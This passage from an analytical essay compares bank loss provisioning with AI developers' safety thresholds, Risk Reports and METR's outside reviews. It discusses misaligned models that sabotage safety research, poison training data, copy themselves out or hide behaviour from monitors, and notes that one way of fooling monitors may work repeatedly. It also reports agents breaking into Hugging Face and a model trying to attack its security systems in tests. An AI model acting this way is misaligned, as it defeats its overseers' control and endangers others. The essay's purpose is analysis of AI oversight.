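Total profit over the three years is £360m either way, and the bank never sets aside too little. But investors see a perfectly steady business, although its profit actually fell by two-thirds between the second and third years.

In the 1990s, American accounting rules, like the international standard IAS 39, did not let banks provision for losses they only expected. Even so, the SEC thought SunTrust had set aside $100 million too much. IFRS 9, which replaced IAS 39, requires banks to provision for expected losses, so a manager can justify a larger provision by pointing to something that might happen.

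Banking supervisors were uneasy about the SEC's position because they worry about bank failures, and generous provisions make a bank safer. The SEC worries about investors who buy shares because of misleading profits. Soon after the SunTrust restatement, the two sides issued a joint statement on loan-loss reserves to calm banks that feared one authority would punish them for obeying the other. A reviewer whose job is to prevent failures will naturally look for estimates that are too low, and can easily let estimates that are too high pass.

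An overlay is easier to see than a change to a model or a scenario, provided the bank reports it separately. It has an amount and a date, and usually a stated reason and a manager who approved it. But the amount is hard to test. Even the ECB's finding that overlays rose with profits may have an innocent explanation, since a prudent manager might put more aside in good years because risky lending builds up then.

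Releasing an overlay often gives better evidence of shading than creating one. When managers release £60m that they had set aside for a possible trade war, a reviewer can ask whether the risk has changed. If the threat has passed or the model now covers it, the bank can justify the release. If the threat is unchanged and the bank has just had a poor year, the release was probably meant to improve the year's profit.

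## Capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers

A bank that wants to look safer can slightly lower its estimate of loan losses. An AI developer usually publishes only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so its discretion is in how it words the threshold and what evidence it accepts that a model has crossed it.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If it could not do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above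 mostly blank until it knew more about the models that would need them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

### Acting on a threshold that nobody can rule out

Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but good test scores were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

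The policy still required a yes or a no for each threshold, and under version 2, of October 2024, doubtful cases counted as a yes. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not make that case for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included tighter security around the model and classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

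This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the expected harm that they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which is the same as:

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If acting cost $20 million and prevented $400 million in harm, to use invented figures, a developer should act whenever the probability of harm is above 5%. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure would do nothing in the zone of ambiguity.

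The probability *p* is an exceedance probability for a capability instead of a level of risk. The public learned only that ASL-3 was active, which could mean a 10% or a 90% chance that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it now acknowledges that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

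OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

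| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
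| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them.

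OpenAI's process begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", the score at which a model may have reached a given capability level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside expert's opinion. It uses "holistic judgment", so a high score alone is not decisive. It then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

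OpenAI therefore makes two yes-or-no judgements about a dangerous model, one about its capability and one about its safeguards, and attaches no probability to either. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team to do this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

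### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert opinion and a few days of internal test results. Like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted before it was sure: it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's activity as an agent.

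Agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored.

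By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

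The outside results were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges (Sol's was 14%), 30% on medium ones (Sol's was 15%) and 39% on hard ones (Sol's was 17%). Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

The first part of OpenAI's definition requires working attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems, and OpenAI described complete attacks on a browser and an operating system. A strict reader could have said that Astra fell short. OpenAI decided that it qualified, which was the less convenient answer for a company about to release a product. The evidence for that decision was good but not conclusive.

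OpenAI assessed its safeguards at the same time. When testers used known tricks to get help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level.

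It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It delayed parts of Astra's development, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run, four days before it published the rating and described the safeguards. OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was under way. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

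OpenAI gave the same rating to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, provided independent evidence on both ratings. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The results bear on the second part of OpenAI's definition, new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and the institute considers that they support both Critical ratings.

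Twelve successes in 12 attempts put the success rate on that network above 78%, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about real companies. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

### Test scores and early warnings

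A developer can avoid most of this judgement by setting a threshold directly on a test score. Elon Musk's company xAI set two such limits in its risk management framework of August 2025. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. These limits apply to a model's behaviour, including its refusals, not to what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

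Anyone with the questions and access to the model can check such a result, but a close result can still depend on chance. On a test with 200 restricted questions, a model would pass if it answered nine and fail if it answered ten. A model with a true answer rate of 6%, above the 5% limit, would pass about 23% of the time. A developer could reduce this error by using more questions, but that would not show that 5% is a safe rate. A public test can also become unreliable if a model is trained on its questions, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, because the model may then score well without being any safer.

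Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on capabilities and uses test scores to warn that a model is approaching one. Its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests for these levels, each with an alert threshold low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the dangerous level. For example, if danger began at a score of about 80% and models gained up to 15 points between rounds of tests, the alert threshold should be 65%. Readers can learn from an alert that a model is getting close to a critical level, which they couldn't learn from a report that the level was "not crossed".

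The margin is hard to choose. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer for further scaling of its models. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It replaced the figure with informal estimates in October 2024.

### Anthropic's line for automated research

Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for models that can do AI research themselves. Such models could speed up progress so much that safety work falls behind.

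| Policy | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Version 2.0, October 2024 | Models that can significantly advance AI development |
| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: AI R&D-4, fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5, dramatically accelerating the growth of AI systems |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | One threshold: fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year |
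| Version 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that the doubling applies to progress in AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress for reasons that probably involve automated research |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not yet require one. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4. It also removed the commitment that, once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would publish an affirmative case that it had dealt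 with the risks.

Under version 3.4, meeting either of two tests is now enough to cross the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The second is whether progress has accelerated dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, so that even faster progress seems likely to follow.

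In Anthropic's example of the doubling, the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, two such years would fit into one, and the scale would grow 81-fold.

The July revision settled a case that earlier versions had left open, in which AI tools keep progress from slowing but don't speed it up. For example, growth might have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year as researchers ran out of easy ideas, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, because two years of threefold growth make ninefold. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace is no faster than before. Its reason is that such a trend may continue without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect the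 start of runaway self-improvement. That purpose is coherent, but AI would be contributing as much to progress as everything else combined, and a company in that position might well have crossed the old AI R&D-4 line.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a speed test, set at five times the 2024 pace of progress. A developer whose progress had tripled because of automated research would probably exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company can show from past experience that its multiple is right. Anthropic says its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

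### The cost of declaring a crossing

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 rewrite was that a company which stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its influence on safety. Another motive, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models were still below the higher thresholds, since reaching one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such a decision would have misled the public about the risk.

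The earlier formula shows how strong this temptation could be. If the safeguards cost $20 million and the harm is $400 million, society is better off with the safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%. But the developer pays the whole cost, and most of the harm would fall on other people. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, or $40 million, the safeguards are in its own interest only when the chance of a crossing is above 50%. If the safeguards cost $50 million instead, they are never in its interest, even when it is certain of a crossing.

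Safeguard costs seem likely to rise. Anthropic says it could afford ASL-3, but it thinks the safeguards for later levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cites the research organisation RAND, which said that meeting its highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Banks face a similar temptation when they decide whether to move a loan to stage 2, and those with little spare capital move fewer loans. AI developers have made far too few threshold decisions for anyone to test whether they behave the same way. In the two best-known cases, Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 resisted the temptation and added safeguards when they only might have crossed a threshold. But both companies could afford the safeguards and released their models soon afterwards, so neither case shows what a developer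 would do if crossing a threshold meant stopping for a year.

Anthropic responded by weakening the consequences of crossing a threshold, which also makes its thresholds less of a restraint on the company. It no longer implies that it will pause whenever it can't keep risk acceptably low, and it presents its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes regular Risk Reports with its overall assessment of the danger. Crossing the automated research threshold still has some consequences. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

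Critics of the rewrite answer that a company has not bound itself to anything if it can change a threshold as its models approach it. The timing in February supports them, because Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. It had also made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from many users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic said so only when the standard was about to apply.

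The timing may be innocent, because people often discover that a threshold is badly worded only when a model gets close enough for the wording to matter. One way to check is to apply both the old and new wordings to the same model, much as JPMorgan could compare its old and new risk models. If a model that crosses the old line falls below the new one, the developer has to defend the change on its merits.

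Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They had been unhappy about the loss of the pause commitment, but they prefer a company that is open about its constraints to one that maintains a promise it won't honor. They also worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. Their preference for honesty is partly persuasive, but in defending it they concede the critics' main point that Anthropic would not have kept to the original threshold.

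### What a fixed line is good for

Despite these problems, a point threshold is quick to apply. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening, after a few days of tests. The next day it announced the conclusion and the work it was pausing. If its staff had first needed to agree on a probability for every level of risk, Astra's training might have continued unchanged while they argued.

People can also agree on a threshold before they know which product it will delay. Anthropic credits its policy with making safeguards a condition of launching a model, and its staff developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. Agreement is harder to reach once a finished model is waiting for release and every month of delay costs money. A distribution does not by itself determine when to delay a release, because someone still has to decide how much probability of disaster is too much.

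Outsiders can also see a breach if the requirement is precise. Anthropic's first policy required it to complete a round of tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. Nobody could measure a failure to "sufficiently minimize" a risk so exactly. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, a change anyone could see by comparing the two versions of the policy.

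## Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports and their outside reviews

Since Anthropic loosened the link between its thresholds and its safeguards, readers have had to rely on its Risk Reports to learn how dangerous it thinks its models are. It published the first on 24 February 2026 and the second, at 186 pages, on 14 August. Anthropic wrote when it introduced the reports that they would "quantify risk", but both grade each risk in words such as "very low" or "low".

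### Who writes, approves and reviews a report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company describes each way a model might cause a catastrophe, what the models can do, how they behave, and which safeguards are in place. It also assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits of its work justify that risk. If Anthropic has departed from a safeguard it described in an earlier report, it must disclose that and the effect on risk.

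The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust need to approve it only if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text.

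Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and if the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The company's own officers, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it approves the reviewer.

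In a full review, Anthropic may withhold only what the law or its legal rights require. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. The reviewer can publish disagreements but cannot make Anthropic change a grade, so the review is external rather than supervisory. Anthropic had not concluded that any model crossed the threshold, so its reviews from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, went beyond what the policy requires.

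### The grades in February and August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February graded four risks. The table compares those grades with the ones for August.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
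| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Readers can easily miss a one-word change in a grade. ai.rud.is's summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts only two increases and describes automated research as staying at "low", though the February table put it at "very low". The summary also notes that Anthropic was less confident about this grade than before, because its models now score too close to the top of its best tests for those tests to measure further progress.

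A risk can also grow without changing its grade. Between the two reports, Anthropic assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged its overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers learned of the increase only because Anthropic added the phrase after "very low". A bank that thought its expected losses had risen would have had to report a larger provision, which would have shown investors the size of the increase.

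### The August argument on misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight ways such a model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself to outside computers. The report divides misalignment into misalignment Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (the model would behave badly across a wide range of situations), and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent (it would appear only in particular situations).

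For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{harm if nobody stops it} \times \text{share left unmitigated}$$

This has the same structure as the Basel formula for a bank's expected loss, but Anthropic fills it in with words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if nobody stops it | Will Anthropic stop it? |
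|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Graded together with harm: low | Graded together with likelihood: low | Likely |

Suppose two readers try to put numbers on the second row. One takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that Anthropic would prevent 80% of the harm, so 20% gets through and the product is 0.02%. The other takes the words to mean 5% and an even chance of prevention, which gives 2.5%, or 125 times as much. Both readings are reasonable. The readers would still have to multiply by the harm such a model would do if nobody stopped it, which has no grade.

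Anthropic used a number for severity in February, when it wrote that it was prioritising sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by 50% or more. But a 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points to a likelihood of 0.1% and 5 points to a likelihood of 10%, so the figure means little without a starting likelihood.

The words are also hard to combine when they describe evidence. Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment from four weaker judgements. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current models' behaviour each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and its knowledge of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

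Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and each argument divides the odds of misalignment by three. After four independent arguments, the odds are 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if the arguments all depend on the same assumption, together they may be little stronger than one alone, which would leave the probability near 25%.

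They do share the assumption that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Anthropic states this openly as its first claim. If a model had such capabilities, a clean record and good test results would both be weak evidence. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. That review may have exposed gaps in the reasoning, but it can't settle whether Claude is hiding something.

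This shared assumption would cause trouble even if Anthropic replaced every word with a number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does not, pervasive misalignment has a probability of 1% and 20% of the harm gets through. If it does, the figures are 10% and 80%. Averaged over the two cases, the likelihood is 1.9% and the share that gets through is 26%, and multiplying these averages gives 0.49%. But the correct method is to multiply within each case first:

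$$0.9 \times (1\% \times 20\%) + 0.1 \times (10\% \times 80\%) = 0.98\%$$

The true figure is twice as high because both factors get worse in the same scenario. Banks avoid this error by calculating the loss separately in each scenario. Anthropic could do the same, using one scenario in which models can hide their behaviour and another in which they can't.

Anthropic's argument for "likely to be mitigated" rests partly on the number of attempts a misaligned model would make. It reasons that such a model would probably make many harmful attempts, many of them where the company monitors its models, and that the company would detect at least one and act on it. If monitoring catches 20% of attempts, a model that makes ten has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, but a model that waits for one good opportunity has only a 20% chance of being caught. The 89% figure also assumes that each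 attempt is an independent chance to catch the model, but a method that fools the monitors once will probably fool them every time.

Anthropic also judges the risk to be low from routes to catastrophe outside its list of eight and from misalignment that someone deliberately plants in a model. Its argument about the unlisted routes is essentially that it looked hard for them. In its guide for nuclear operators, the NRC is more cautious about the size of unanalysed risks.

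The breakdown is still more useful than a label alone, because a reader who thinks that models can already hide their intentions can see which of Anthropic's claims fail as a result. Readers of Lloyds's accounts can similarly substitute a different scenario weight, but they can also calculate a new total, which Anthropic's readers cannot.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic wrote in August that its evidence on misalignment could still support the grade "very low". It raised the grade mainly because it had become more uncertain overall.

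Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise an estimate of a very small risk. Suppose a company gives a 95% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is 1%. The mean is about 0.06%. If surprising incidents lead it to change those chances to 90% and 10%, the mean rises to about 0.11%, even though the most likely level of risk is still 0.01%. Anthropic's change makes sense if its grades describe something like a mean, but if they describe the most likely level, greater uncertainty alone wouldn't justify a higher grade.

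A bank manager who adds an overlay makes the same kind of adjustment. Anthropic meets one of the usual standards for overlays, because it disclosed the grade its arguments supported, the grade after the adjustment, and the reason for the change. But an overlay also has an amount, and a reader can't tell from "low" whether the additional uncertainty doubled Anthropic's estimate or multiplied it by 50. The reason, "greater overall uncertainty", is broad, like the umbrella overlays that the ECB criticised, and it doesn't specify what evidence would bring the grade back down. Without such a condition, Anthropic could return to "very low" whenever it felt more confident.

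The change from "very low" to "low" had few consequences for Anthropic, since its policy requires no extra safeguards for it. This probably made it easier to be candid. A bank, by contrast, takes a charge against its profit when it moves a loan to stage 2.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The grade for known chemical and biological weapons went up for a different reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers were not running on 133 million exchanges between its models and about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic discovered the gap late and raised the grade retroactively.

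Anthropic wrote the February report in the tenth month of the gap, and listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards behind its grade of "very low but not negligible". Those classifiers did not cover the 50,000 people, who are a large group even though people hired by a company are probably less likely than anonymous customers to want a biological weapon.

Analysts using a probability distribution might well have missed this too, because people who believe a safeguard is running seldom ask how likely it is to be off. The omission matters most when the safeguard is good. Suppose classifiers stop 99.9% of the dangerous requests they see, but 1% of all requests never reach them. About 1.1% of dangerous requests then get through, 11 times the 0.1% expected from tests of the classifiers. Making sure the classifiers cover all users would reduce that figure far more than improving them would.

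Accountants would treat Anthropic's two adjustments differently. A bank that becomes less certain about the future changes its current estimate, but a bank that discovers it had its facts wrong corrects the earlier figure, as JPMorgan did when it restated its value-at-risk. Anthropic's grades show both adjustments as a rise to "low", although the first reflects a judgement about what the company doesn't know and the second reflects an error with known start and end dates and a known number of affected exchanges.

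### METR's reviews

METR had examined Anthropic's reasoning more than once before it reviewed a Risk Report. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) reviewed the separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR says Anthropic gave it five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In May METR reviewed the February grade for automated research, using this material and other non-public information. The evidence for the "very low" grade came largely from a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about their use of the model, in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the survey and the coarse answer options, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such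 questions.

One answer matters in a group that small. If 15 people all answered no to a question, as many as 18% of the whole staff could still answer yes, at the usual 95% level of confidence, even if the 15 were a random sample. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked a danger that comes before full automation, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work.

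METR would probably have disagreed with the grade if it had seen only the published evidence. But it accepted "very low" because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had reported the model doing so. Anthropic's label was probably right, but the argument for it was poor, and a reader who saw only the label could not have known that. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so a reviewer without formal powers can still influence what a company publishes.

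METR's review of the August argument on misalignment followed on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its comments did not change any of METR's conclusions. In his newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised the outcome as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

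The third review, on automated research, came out on 5 November and drew on much more evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

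These two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. The disagreement about the threshold still matters. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a plausible crossing would have counted as a crossing, but under version 3.4 a model crosses the automated research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. Anthropic's figures showed its models improving at an accelerating pace, though not at the doubled rate that the threshold requires. With evidence that close to the threshold, the result may depend mainly on whether Anthropic has to show that a model crossed it or that it did not.

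"Plausible" could mean a 15% chance or a 60% chance, and readers can't easily form their own estimate. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

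The public therefore knows more about how METR reached its view in May, when the evidence was weak, than in November, when the evidence was much stronger. This may be unavoidable when the evidence includes research secrets, and bank supervisors also keep most of what they see confidential. But a probability would likely reveal less than the data behind it. If METR had put the chance of a crossing at 30%, for example, readers would have learned how close the case was without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

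### Critics and defenders

Before the two autumn reviews appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had begun to receive such access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reported that the six can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team and that Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis.

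Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted, and that METR is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who live with its staff or have family or romantic relationships with them, but it does not bar friendships. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors.

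Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of the ECB, which began imposing provisioning requirements on banks that ignored its findings. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be candid fits its reviews less well, because METR published the miscounted survey answer and contradicted the company on whether a threshold might have been crossed. But METR has not rejected any of Anthropic's grades, so nobody knows how either side would behave if it did.

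Mowshowitz defends the reports themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he was wrong to expect little from them, because Anthropic revealed a lot of information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. The missing classifiers are a good example. This is an argument for the 186 pages more than for the one-word grades, since a reader could have learned about the contractors from a report without grades.

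He also expects AI companies to modify a threshold when a model seems to have crossed it without doing harm. If METR is right about July, Anthropic may already be in this position with automated research. By its own timetable, Anthropic has to publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. It will then have to defend its judgement that no model had crossed the threshold or change it.

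## Attempts to estimate AI risk as a distribution

Developers mostly publish thresholds and labels, but some outside researchers have estimated AI risk in numbers, usually with a range around each one.

Koessler and colleagues don't think anyone can yet estimate AI risk well enough to base a release decision on the estimate alone. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. They would treat a direct risk estimate as one consideration among several and give it more weight as the methods improved.

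They see a benefit in setting a limit on risk even while estimates are poor. A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. Committing to a limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to look at an estimate and then decide that the level is acceptable, though it can still skew the estimate, as banks have done.

### From a risk limit to a test score

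*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such a limit into quantities engineers can measure. A company first states a risk tolerance, such as a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses an indicator of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and an indicator of how well its safeguards work. For each level of danger, it calculates how good the safeguards must be to keep risk within the tolerance.

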